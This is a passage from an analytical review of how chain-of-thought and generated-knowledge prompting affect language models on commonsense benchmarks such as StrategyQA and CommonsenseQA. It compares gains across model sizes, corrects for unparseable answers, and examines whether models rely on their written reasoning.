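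Average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.7% on the commonsense benchmarks and from 22.6% to 50.2% in mathematics. The commonsense results varied considerably by benchmark. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on StrategyQA, 2.3 on WinoGrande and 0.1 on PIQA, but fell by 1.3 points on each of Social IQa and CommonsenseQA.

Hidden reasoning in the direct answers probably doesn't explain these small gains. Sprague and colleagues recorded how far into each response the answer began. On the commonsense benchmarks, the average position was at most 46 characters for every model with the direct prompt, and between 150 and 1,237 characters with the reasoning prompt. The wording of the reasoning prompt also made little difference when the researchers tried four common versions with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets.

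Sprague and colleagues then tested which gains were statistically significant, using a strict threshold because they were making 182 comparisons across the commonsense, knowledge and "soft reasoning" benchmarks. Only 59 gains met it, and 26 of those were on two versions of MMLU, where reasoning mostly helped with the mathematical questions. Among the commonsense benchmarks, the main exception was StrategyQA, with a consistent improvement in 10 of the 14 models. The researchers suggest that its gains are still far below those in mathematics because each step is easy to carry out once the model has thought of it.

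### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 at two sizes

The experiment includes two model families with published sizes, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2 (7 and 72 billion). The table, calculated from the paper's appendix, gives the direct score, the score with reasoning and, in brackets, the gain in points. Sprague and colleagues ran few-shot prompts on only two of the five benchmarks.

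| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 68.6 → 73.7 (+5.1) | 83.8 → 85.3 (+1.5) | 54.8 → 63.2 (+8.4) | 76.9 → 81.7 (+4.8) |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 → 66.5 (+3.2) | 81.2 → 84.2 (+3.0) | 60.7 → 67.1 (+6.4) | 80.7 → 81.9 (+1.2) |
| PIQA | 84.2 → 85.0 (+0.8) | 90.6 → 91.8 (+1.2) | 86.2 → 84.3 (−1.9) | 89.1 → 92.9 (+3.8) |
| Social IQa | 73.5 → 73.5 (0.0) | 80.9 → 78.7 (−2.2) | 39.3 → 37.3 (−2.0) | 80.4 → 80.5 (+0.1) |
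| CommonsenseQA | 74.9 → 68.5 (−6.4) | 84.4 → 83.5 (−0.9) | 79.0 → 78.5 (−0.5) | 87.3 → 87.4 (+0.1) |
| StrategyQA, few-shot | 65.8 → 74.4 (+8.6) | 84.2 → 87.1 (+2.9) | 58.9 → 71.9 (+13.0) | 80.1 → 83.2 (+3.1) |
| CommonsenseQA, few-shot | 76.5 → 74.0 (−2.5) | 84.6 → 84.7 (+0.1) | 72.9 → 80.3 (+7.4) | 87.8 → 88.4 (+0.6) |

Model size makes almost no difference to the average gain over the five zero-shot rows. Both Llama models gain 0.5 points, and the Qwen models gain 2.1 and 2.0.

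The effect of model size on gains from reasoning varies by benchmark. On StrategyQA, the smaller model gains more in both families with either kind of prompt. On WinoGrande, it gains much more in Qwen but only 0.2 points more in Llama, a negligible difference. On PIQA and zero-shot CommonsenseQA, the larger model gains more in both families. On Social IQa, the smaller Llama and the larger Qwen gain more, while on few-shot CommonsenseQA the larger Llama and the smaller Qwen do.

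Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA, the same rough calculation used for PaLM's gains gives a margin of error of 4 to 5 points for the difference between two models' gains.

### Correcting for unparseable answers

Sprague and colleagues also published how often their program could not extract an answer from a response. Most of these rates are under 3%, but a few are larger than the gains in question. With the reasoning prompt, 8.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on CommonsenseQA were unparseable, against 1.1% of its direct answers. That difference could account for most of its 6.4-point loss. For Qwen 2 72B on PIQA, direct answers were unparseable more often than reasoned ones, at 5.5% against 0.3%.

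The next table gives the gains after a rough correction, which divides each score by the share of responses that the program could read. It leaves out few-shot StrategyQA because the paper doesn't give the share of unreadable responses for that test.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +5.8 | +2.7 |
| WinoGrande | +3.3 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
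| PIQA | +1.0 | +1.2 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Social IQa | +0.2 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, few-shot | −1.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The two families now agree closely on StrategyQA, where the gain falls from just under 6 points to between 2 and 3. On CommonsenseQA, every gain is within 2 points of zero. Qwen 2 7B's 7.4-point few-shot gain has disappeared because 9.9% of its direct answers were unparseable. Nearly all the reversals have shrunk to about a point or less.

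The correction assumes that the researchers counted unparseable answers as wrong, which is usual. For two logic benchmarks they substituted random guesses, and if they did the same here, the correction should be smaller. The correction also assumes that the unparseable answers would have been right as often as the rest. This is doubtful for long responses that never reached a conclusion, since the model may have failed to finish on the hardest questions.

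Still, the correction can reverse the result for a single model. Google's Gemma 2 9B appears to gain 7.3 points on StrategyQA, but 11.7% of its direct answers could not be parsed, and after correction it loses 1.3 points.

Unparseable answers can't explain some odd scores in the experiment. Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, scored 31.2% on StrategyQA with the zero-shot direct prompt, even though the program extracted an answer from every response. Guessing would give 50%, and always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would come much closer to 50% than the model did. Either the program misread many of the answers or something about the prompt's format misled the model.

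The few-shot direct prompt gave a similar score, 30.9%. With few-shot reasoning the model reached 57.9%, a gain of 27.0 points, by far the largest on any commonsense benchmark in the experiment. About 19 of those points only bring the model up to chance. This gain may largely reflect the format of the answers, and an average over small models that includes it would be badly misleading.

Qwen 2 7B's scores on Social IQa look suspicious for the same reason. It scored 39.3% with the direct prompt, where guessing gives 33.3%, yet it scored 79.0% on CommonsenseQA. Two other capable small models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, did about as badly on Social IQa, while the weaker Llama 2 7B scored 55.9%. The Social IQa gains of Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small probably mean very little.

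### StrategyQA then and now

On StrategyQA, the gain from reasoning prompts shrinks with model size in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. In the 2022 result, PaLM's gain instead grew with size, from −2.1 points at 8 billion parameters to 9.2 at 540 billion.

The results may differ partly because the models started at different levels of accuracy. PaLM 540B answered 68.6% of the questions correctly without reasoning, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score, so the largest model in one study was about as accurate as a small model in the other. Both results could be right if gains from reasoning first rise and then fall as accuracy without reasoning improves. The fall would partly be a ceiling effect, since better models have fewer errors left to fix.

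Direct accuracy doesn't fully explain how reasoning affects a model's score. PaLM 8B and Qwen 2 7B are nearly the same size, and both scored about 55% without reasoning. With reasoning, PaLM lost 2.1 points, while Qwen gained 8.4, or 5.8 after the correction. Instruction tuning is the most obvious explanation, but the two models also differ in their training data and in the prompts they received.

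The fall in the gain within each family is also based on only two model sizes, so the gain could decline steadily between 8 and 70 billion parameters, peak at 20 billion, or drop suddenly at 60 billion. The experiment did not test models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which Sprague and colleagues state were not their focus.

Comparing models from different families doesn't fill these gaps. On zero-shot StrategyQA, uncorrected gains for the five models listed at 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 5.1 points (Llama 3.1 8B) to 10.3 (Mistral 7B). That 5.2-point spread among models of almost the same size is larger than the 3.6-point difference between the two sizes of Llama 3.1.

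*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tests smaller models. Its 20 models include Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, IBM's Granite 3.3 at 2 and 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 at 3 and 14 billion. The reasoning prompt differs from the direct prompt only by ending with "Let's think step by step." This allows a clean comparison of the prompts, but the study still covers only two sizes from each of these families.

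### Models below 7 billion parameters

*Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) reports that prompting helps small models more than large ones. The claim is mainly about the paper's own method, argument generation, in which the model writes arguments for and against every option, ranks them, and chooses the option with the strongest case. In another version, the model is asked what would have to be true for each option to be right.

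The researchers' method raised average scores over ordinary zero-shot answers by 4.66 points in models under 7 billion parameters, 4.94 in models of 7 to 8 billion, and 0.45 in the two largest. They suggest that large models already reach the right answer without help and also write persuasive arguments for wrong options.

These averages cover nine tasks, including tests of social bias and open-ended writing, and the commonsense results are very different from them. On CommonsenseQA, the version based on assumptions lowered the scores of all nine models, by 1.1 to 19.5 points. On StrategyQA, it lowered the scores of eight of the nine models.

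The overall gains in small models come from other tests. Gemma 2B, for example, went from 0.0% to 55.4% on DiFair, a test of gender bias, when it used the version with arguments for and against. The initial score of exactly zero looks like another format problem. Without DiFair, the model's average score would have fallen by about a point.

The same paper reports results for ordinary zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which are more relevant to the question. The table shows the eight models with known sizes.

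| Model | CommonsenseQA, direct | Gain | StrategyQA, direct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 69.5 | −9.5 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 43.2 | −1.4 | 55.5 | −6.1 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 68.0 | −1.3 | 64.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 69.3 | −0.2 | 66.4 | −8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8 | +0.1 | 61.6 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.3 | +0.1 | 65.9 | +8.3 |
| Aya 35B | 85.8 | −3.4 | 67.7 | +14.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | +0.4 | 72.8 | +1.9 |

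All three models under 7 billion parameters lose accuracy on CommonsenseQA with reasoning prompts, and none gains more than 0.4 points on StrategyQA. These results give no sign that the prompts help the smallest models most. Qwen 2 1.5B's loss of 9.5 points is too large to be sampling error, though the paper doesn't report how many of the model's answers were unparseable.

Llama 3 follows the same pattern as Llama 3.1. Its gain on StrategyQA falls from 8.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 1.9 points at 70 billion. But Aya, which has 35 billion parameters, has the largest gain in the table, and Gemma 7B has the largest loss on StrategyQA.

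The StrategyQA figures are also quite imprecise. All of them are close to multiples of 1/229, so the test almost certainly had 229 questions. With that few questions, each gain has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and only Aya's gain is clearly larger than that.

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 open models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B, and report an even lower critical threshold for reasoning of about 1.6 billion parameters. This would be about a sixtieth of the 100 billion that people inferred from the 2022 work.

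The threshold applies to only two of their seven tasks. One is CommonsenseQA, for which they reused the worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022. GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 19.57%, while Stable LM 2, with 1.64 billion, scored 43.00%. The other is proof by contradiction, one of six kinds of logical deduction they tested with made-up facts. GPT-2 XL got none of the 100 proofs right, and a tuned version of Stable LM 2 got 22.

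Among the other kinds of deduction, the jump for proof by cases came between 0.8 and 1.1 billion parameters. Every model scored above 95% on three simpler rules.

Hsiao and Dutta's paper has no direct-answer condition, so its results show the models' accuracy with reasoning but not how much reasoning improved it. Stable LM 2 might have scored 43% on CommonsenseQA without writing any steps, in which case the jump from GPT-2 XL would reflect greater knowledge rather than a benefit from reasoning.

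Size is also unlikely to have caused the jump. The two models on either side of it, GPT-2 and Stable LM 2, differ by about 7% in parameters and by five years in age. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and Stable LM 2 on much larger and more varied collections. Hsiao and Dutta acknowledge that Apple's OpenELM models, which go up to 3 billion parameters, don't fit the threshold.

The paper's fine-tuning results are further evidence against a fixed threshold. OpenELM 270M scored 3% on proof by contradiction before it was trained on worked proofs and 46% afterward. The tuned Stable LM 2, which is six times as large, scored 22%.

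### Harder questions and longer answers

Ordinary commonsense questions may be too easy to need reasoning steps, which could explain the small gains. To address this, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark in *Com²*. They used a language model to write chains of causes and effects, then changed the chains and turned them into questions. Some questions are about the long-term result of an event, and others add a sudden event that leads to an unusual outcome. A second set of questions comes from detective stories.

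Accuracy levelled off at around 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 scored 30.3% at 1 billion parameters and 50.1% at 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 scored 55.8% at 8 billion. Qwen 2.5 scored 56.9% at 7 billion, 57.0% at 14 billion and 57.8% at 32 billion.

Every model had to reason before answering, so these scores can't show how much reasoning helped either. Qwen 2.5's scores are flat across model sizes, which could mean that the gain from reasoning shrinks with size, if larger models score higher than smaller ones without reasoning, or that it stays the same.

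Xiong and colleagues also found that longer outputs did not reliably raise accuracy. The clearest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and Open-O1, a version of it that another team had trained to write long reasoning. Open-O1 scored lower on the main questions (50.3% against 58.0%) but higher on the detective stories (61.8% against 53.6%). This comparison is only suggestive, because training a model to reason isn't the same as using a reasoning prompt.

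Most of Open-O1's advantage on the detective stories came from questions with several correct options. On these, one wrong choice reduces the score to zero, while choosing only some of the right options earns partial credit. A model that selects fewer options can therefore score higher without reasoning better.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on questions that don't test commonsense. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy a little in models without built-in reasoning, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions the models would otherwise have answered correctly. Many recent models reasoned without being asked, and the request made little difference for them.

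If models write at length even without being asked to reason, a useful experiment may be to limit the length of their answers. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that large models miss questions they could answer correctly because they write too much. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 questions without instructing them to reason. On 115 of the questions, models of up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than the largest ones. These included 29 of the 300 questions from CommonsenseQA.

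Hakim then gave those 115 questions to three small and four large models again, this time with a limit on length. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points, and the small models' fell by 3.1. On the CommonsenseQA questions, the small models' lead shrank from 56.0 points to 21.6.

Hakim's choice of questions undermines this result. The large models had done badly on all of them, getting only 40.2% right before the limit. Almost any change of prompt will flip some borderline answers, and when most answers start out wrong, most of the flips will be improvements. The small models started at 84.4%, so the same effect would lower their score.

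Shorter answers may still have helped, but this experiment can't separate their effect from that of choosing questions the large models had failed. To do so, Hakim would need to run the same test on the other 271 CommonsenseQA questions, where the large models had no deficit and a length limit could introduce errors as well as fix them.

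## Experiments that vary who writes the reasoning and who uses it

When one model both writes the reasoning and uses it, changing its size affects both jobs at once. Researchers can separate these effects by having one model write the text and another read it, then changing the size of only one. Liu and colleagues did this with generated knowledge prompting and found that increasing the size of one model raises the gain from prompting, while increasing the size of the other lowers it.

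### How a statement changes the answer

In generated knowledge prompting, each option keeps its best score. If *P* is the reader's probability for option *a*, *q* is the question and *k*₁ to *k*₂₀ are the 20 statements, that score is

*S*(*a*) = max { *P*(*a* | *q*), *P*(*a* | *k*₁, *q*), …, *P*(*a* | *k*₂₀, *q*) }

The answer is the option with the highest *S*(*a*).

One CommonsenseQA question is "Where does a heifer's master live?" From the question alone, the reader gave "slaughter house" a probability of 0.89 and the correct answer, "farm house", 0.01. Adding the statement "The master of a heifer is a farmer" before the question raised "farm house" to 0.92. Under this rule, "slaughter house" keeps its 0.89, so "farm house" wins by only 0.03 and would have lost if the statement had raised it to 0.85.

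A confidently wrong reader is therefore hard to correct. The rule also doesn't account for whether a statement is true, so a false statement that makes the reader 95% sure of a wrong option is chosen over a true one that makes it 90% sure of the right option.

Even so, taking the maximum worked slightly better than the alternatives. On QASC, a set of grade-school science questions with eight options, it scored 58.3%, against 56.3% for adding the probabilities and 55.9% for multiplying them. Accuracy generally rose with the number of statements up to 20, then began to fall, perhaps because more of the extra statements were bad.

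### Changing one size at a time

Liu and colleagues ran their size experiments on NumerSense, in which a model fills a blank with "no" or a number word from "zero" to "ten". On an item about how many shells clams have, the reader scored "no" at 0.37 and "two" at 0.18. When it was given the statement "Clams have a bivalve shell," its score for "two" rose to 0.89.

The first experiment kept GPT-3 as the generator and varied the size of the reader, using models from Google's T5 family. The gain from the statements grew steeply as the reader got smaller. With the statements, the smallest T5 matched the 3-billion-parameter T5 without them, and T5-large, with 0.77 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 answering directly. Smaller readers start with more wrong answers, though, so a larger gain in points doesn't show that they used the statements better.

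The researchers then kept the 11-billion-parameter T5 as the reader and changed the size of the GPT-3 model that wrote the statements.

| GPT-3 generator | Gain for the 11B reader |
|---|---|
| 0.4B | Not significant |
| 1.3B | Not significant |
| 6.7B | +5.0 |
| 175B | +10.5 |

This is unusually clear evidence about cause because the reader, the questions and the direct accuracy of 67.5% are the same in every row. A ceiling effect can't explain the differences, so the larger generators must have written text that was more useful to this reader.

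GPT-3 gained 9.0 points when it was given its own statements, almost as much as the far smaller T5. So the gain doesn't necessarily shrink as the model using the statements gets larger, although the comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 and T5 come from different families. Liu and colleagues describe this as amplifying knowledge that the model already has. GPT-3 could generate facts that it failed to use when it answered directly.

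The NumerSense scores are all multiples of half a point, so this part of the benchmark almost certainly had 200 questions. With that many questions, the rough calculation used for PaLM's gains gives each gain here a margin of error of about 9 points. The 10.5-point gain exceeds this margin, and the 175B generator also added 8.4 points on the full test set. The 5.0-point gain from the 6.7B generator is much less certain.

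### Does the content of the statements matter?

Liu and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have helped, especially with 20 chances to find a statement that made the reader confident. They had GPT-3 write random sentences without seeing the question. They also had it write 20 direct answers, which they placed before the question as they had the statements. The table gives the gains from each kind of text for readers with 11 billion parameters. "Tuned" means the reader had further training on question answering.

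| Benchmark and reader | Direct | Random sentences | GPT-3's answers | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, untuned | 67.5 | +1.0 | +5.5 | +10.5 |
| QASC, untuned | 48.2 | +1.2 | +4.3 | +10.2 |
| QASC, tuned | 81.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, untuned | 39.9 | −18.1 | +12.0 | +7.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, tuned | 85.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Random sentences added at most 1.2 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on NumerSense and QASC. On CommonsenseQA, they lowered the untuned reader model's score to 21.8%, about the same as guessing. The random sentences probably led the model to assign high probabilities to arbitrary options, which the scoring rule then selected.

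Untuned T5 gained more on CommonsenseQA from GPT-3's answers than from GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 alone scored 71.6% on this benchmark, compared with T5's 39.9%, so the statements may have helped partly by containing clues to GPT-3's more accurate answers. This explanation fits NumerSense less well, because GPT-3 alone scored 60.5% there, below T5, yet its statements raised T5's score to 78.0%.

The tuned readers' results matter most for the question of size, because tuning cut the gain on CommonsenseQA from 7.4 points to 0.2 without changing the number of parameters. Out of 1,221 questions, the tuned reader got a net two more right with the statements and a net three more with the random sentences. A ceiling effect explains only part of the drop, because the share of errors removed also fell, from 12% to 1%. If tuning can remove a gain at a fixed size, training might also explain why a gain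 disappears between a small model and a large one.

The quality of GPT-3's statements was a major limit on how much they helped both QASC readers. The benchmark's creators wrote each question from two facts. When Liu and colleagues gave the readers those facts, the untuned reader gained 28.7 points and the tuned one gained 8.3. GPT-3's statements produced roughly a third of those gains.

Expert ratings of the statements behind fixes and breaks on NumerSense and QASC suggest the same conclusion. Across fixes and breaks combined, the experts judged 83% of the statements to be factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. Of the harmful statements behind breaks, 86% were false. Larger generators may help more because they write fewer false statements, but testing that would require ratings of the smaller generators' statements too.

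### Smaller generators

*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of this method, used much smaller models. A generator wrote questions and then answered them. One WinoGrande item asks whether Brett or Ian found a job less quickly after graduation, given that one of them had an internship. The researchers supplied the opening "What is the purpose of", and the generator completed it with "the internship?" and answered that the purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs. The reader scored each option with each of these clarifications and kept the best score, much as in Liu and colleagues' later method.

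The table gives the gains for four sizes of GPT-2, averaged over all the readers. The last column shows the result of replacing the generated text with fragments of up to five words from Google's counts of common phrases. Each fragment contains a word from the question and a word from an option.

| Benchmark | GPT-2 (117M) | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL (1.54B) | Google fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
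| PIQA | +3.80 | +3.89 | +3.88 | +3.96 | +4.36 |
| Social IQa | +1.66 | +1.75 | +1.95 | +2.24 | +1.49 |
| WinoGrande | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.58 | −3.09 | −3.26 | −3.65 | −0.30 |

A thirteenfold increase in generator size changed the gain by no more than 0.6 points on any of these benchmarks. The gain varied far more from one benchmark to another. Because the figures are averages over readers, they don't show whether small readers benefited more than large ones.

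On PIQA, the phrase fragments helped slightly more than any GPT-2 model. Crowd workers rated as helpful only about 40% of the clarifications that fixed an answer. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that some of the clarifications judged unhelpful worked by adding relevant words. That would help explain why generator size hardly mattered, since a small model can produce related words almost as well as a larger one.

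Liu and colleagues later used the self-talk templates with GPT-3 as the generator and T5 11B as the reader. The CommonsenseQA score rose by 5.5 points, whereas GPT-2's clarifications had lowered scores by 3 to 4 points. This fits the idea that a generator must be fairly large to help on this benchmark, but the reader also changed.

Training can make up for a generator's small size, at least on familiar kinds of questions. In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) first trained a 0.77-billion-parameter T5 to imitate statements written by a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it when a statement changed a reader's answer from wrong to right, and to penalise it for the reverse. The next table compares the trained model, Rainier, with the GPT-3 model it imitated, using a reader that also had 0.77 billion parameters.

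| Benchmark | In Rainier's training? | Direct | Gain with Rainier (0.77B) | Gain with GPT-3 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 61.4 | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| Social IQa | Yes | 53.8 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| PIQA | Yes | 63.7 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | Yes | 53.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| HellaSwag | No | 35.0 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| NumerSense | No | 26.5 | +3.5 | +11.5 |

Rainier beat a generator about 16 times its size on three of the four benchmarks it had trained on, but fell well behind on NumerSense. Without this training, the same T5 as a generator lowered the reader's average score by 1.8 points on five benchmarks from the training set and by 2.9 points on four others. With training, it raised those averages by 5.3 and 1.9 points. So the size at which a generator becomes useful depends on how it was trained.

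The researchers also tried Rainier with readers of other sizes. The smallest reader gained the most on the training benchmarks, but the next size up gained the most on the unfamiliar ones, presumably because the smallest reader was too weak there to use the statements. The NumerSense pattern, in which the gain grew as the reader shrank, therefore doesn't hold on every benchmark.

Liu, Hallinan and colleagues left chain-of-thought prompting out of their comparison because, they wrote, it relies on emergent abilities that models of this size lack. As this omission shows, researchers who believed the rule drawn from the 2022 papers had little reason to collect evidence that might have contradicted it.

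### Replacing or moving the reasoning

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the same model writes the reasoning and uses it to answer, so researchers can't vary model size separately for the two steps. They can still change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Wei and colleagues tested two replacements for reasoning before the answer, using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. In one, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer. If reasoning helped only by giving the model more computation before it answered, the dots should have helped too. In the other, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. The worked reasoning in the prompt might still have helped the model recall relevant knowledge, but the model could not use its own steps to reach the answer.

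| What LaMDA 137B wrote | Dates | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.5 | 59.5 |
| Dots, then answer | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 20.9 | 63.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 26.8 | 85.8 |

Neither replacement came close to the full gain. The 2.1 and 3.5 points on sports are about as large as the variation from reordering the worked examples. On these tasks, the model needed to write the steps before it answered.

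However, dates and sports are favourable cases because both tasks follow short, regular procedures. Wei and colleagues didn't report these replacements for CommonsenseQA or StrategyQA, or for any smaller LaMDA model. The results therefore don't show whether small models use their reasoning in the same way.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. All the models were trained as helpful assistants. For each question, the researchers checked whether the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters in both cases, so unparseable answers can't have distorted the comparison.

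Two of the tasks, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions), depend largely on everyday knowledge. On both, reasoning changed the answer more often in the 13-billion-parameter model than in smaller models or the 175-billion-parameter one. The same was true of four other tasks, and the two exceptions were algebra and formal logic problems.

Lanham and colleagues suggest different reasons for the two ends of this pattern. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning on these tasks, probably because they couldn't yet reason well enough. The largest model could often predict the answer confidently without reasoning.

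Reasoning can change a wrong answer to a right one, a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another. At 175 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 2.7 points, from about 82% to 84%, and changed fewer than 10% of the answers. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, from about 71% to 66%. Reasoning changed far more answers on a logic test than on either of these tasks, but raised accuracy on that test by only 1.0 point.

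On HellaSwag, reasoning affected accuracy most favourably at 13 billion parameters, the same size at which it changed the most answers. On OpenBookQA, these did not happen at the same size.

The researchers also repeated the dots test on all eight tasks with a 175-billion-parameter model. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any task, and long rows of dots slightly lowered it on OpenBookQA. Rewording the reasoning made little difference on almost all tasks, so the gains probably didn't depend on its exact phrasing.

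### When the last line contradicts the reasoning

A model could depend on its reasoning text without following the argument, for instance by copying the answer from the last line. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* by giving models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer.

Most of the study concerns mathematics, but it includes 150 commonsense questions about social situations, time, space, causes and hypothetical events. The answers are words or phrases, such as "grateful", so a model can't succeed just by picking out a number. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 3B.

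| Text given with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Correct reasoning and answer | 82% |
| Error in the second-to-last step | 83% |
| Last step, with the answer, deleted | 35% |
| Error in the last step | 29% |
| Correct reasoning, wrong final answer | 10% |

The model gave the wrong final answer in 76% of cases when the text ended with one. An error in the step before the answer had no measurable effect. But the reasoning wasn't useless, because the model still scored 35% when the answer line was missing, against 9% with no text at all. (The jump from 9% to 82% isn't comparable with the gains elsewhere, since the supplied text contained the correct answer.)

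The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer slightly less often, in 66% of cases. It scored 85% with the correct text and 13% with no text. With 150 questions, the margin of error on the 10-point difference between the two models is about 10 points, so the commonsense results give only weak evidence of an effect of model size.

The mathematics results suggest that larger models are less likely to follow the wrong answer. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 followed it in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. But these percentages depend heavily on the set-up. When the final line was worded more strongly, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer every time. Size alone doesn't determine the result either, since two other models with 14 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 30% and 48% of cases.

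People supplied the text in most of these tests, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently. Garcia checked this on mathematics problems that Qwen 2.5 3B had solved correctly. When the model reread its own steps with a wrong answer attached, it followed that answer in 69% of cases, much as it had with supplied text. Small models may therefore work out the answer mostly while writing their reasoning, then largely repeat whatever conclusion they wrote. If so, a small model's accuracy with chain of thought depends mainly on how well it writes out its reasoning.

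The same finding makes another of Lanham and colleagues' tests harder to interpret. In that test, they cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, but cutting the last sentence often removes the stated answer as well as a reasoning step. Their comparison between model sizes mostly avoids this problem because it uses either complete reasoning or none.

### What happens when one model does both jobs

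As a model grows, it writes better reasoning, which raises the gain from reasoning prompts, but it also answers better without them, which lowers the gain. If the reasoning improves first and the direct answers improve later, the gain will rise and then fall. That would fit the StrategyQA results from PaLM and Llama 3.1 and the HellaSwag results from Lanham and colleagues' models.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only one experiment here found a clear effect from varying generator size alone, and it used one reader and about 200 questions about numbers. A proper test would cross several generators with several readers from one size series, including cases where a model reads its own text, on both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Liu and colleagues tested self-reading only with GPT-3.

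The generators are also old, and current small models have had much more training. Rainier's results suggest that the extra training could matter a lot, so the failure of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 is poor evidence that a current model of that size would fail.

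## Small models trained to reason before answering

Training made Rainier's small generator useful, and it might also make chain-of-thought prompting useful for small models. A small model that gains nothing from writing out steps may be too small to benefit, or it may never have learned to write useful ones. Researchers can test these explanations by training small models on good reasoning.

Most of these studies compare two copies of a model, one trained to write reasoning before its answer and the other trained to write only the answer. The difference between their scores isn't quite a gain as defined earlier, because the two copies have different parameters after training. Writing the reasoning may help at test time, or training on it may have improved the model in some other way. To separate these effects, researchers would also need to test the first copy when it answers without writing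 any reasoning.

### Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, used a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the teacher and Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, as students. The method has four steps:

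1. The researchers wrote reasoning for about ten questions per task, or reused reasoning from earlier papers, and put these worked examples in the teacher's prompt.
2. The teacher wrote 30 rationales for each training question. A rationale is a short passage of reasoning that ends in an answer. Random sampling made the 30 differ from one another.
3. When they had an answer key, the researchers discarded every rationale that reached a wrong answer. This removed 40.4% of the rationales for CommonsenseQA.
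4. They trained the student to write the rationale and the answer when given only the question.

One CommonsenseQA question describes a man in an attic who swats away a bee, and asks what the single bee soon became. Before training, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT wrote that "only soft drink is used to describe a swarm of bees" and then chose "countryside". After training, it wrote that only swarms have bees and chose "swarm".

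The next table gives this model's scores on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel. QuaRel is a set of questions about how quantities relate, such as whether a carpet or an ice rink is rougher if the carpet has more friction. Training used the answer key for every trained student in the table.

| Benchmark | Chance | Untrained, direct | Untrained, reasoning | Trained on answers only | Trained on 1 rationale per question | Trained on 30 |
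|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.5 | 17.9 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| QuaRel | 50.0 | 9.7 | 39.6 | 59.0 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.0 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 60.2 | 50.0 | 67.0 |

Most of the rise on CommonsenseQA from 17.9% to 67.0% is unrelated to reasoning, since training on answers alone brought the score to 63.0%. The untrained scores are also nearly useless as a baseline, because several are so far below chance that many answers probably could not be parsed.

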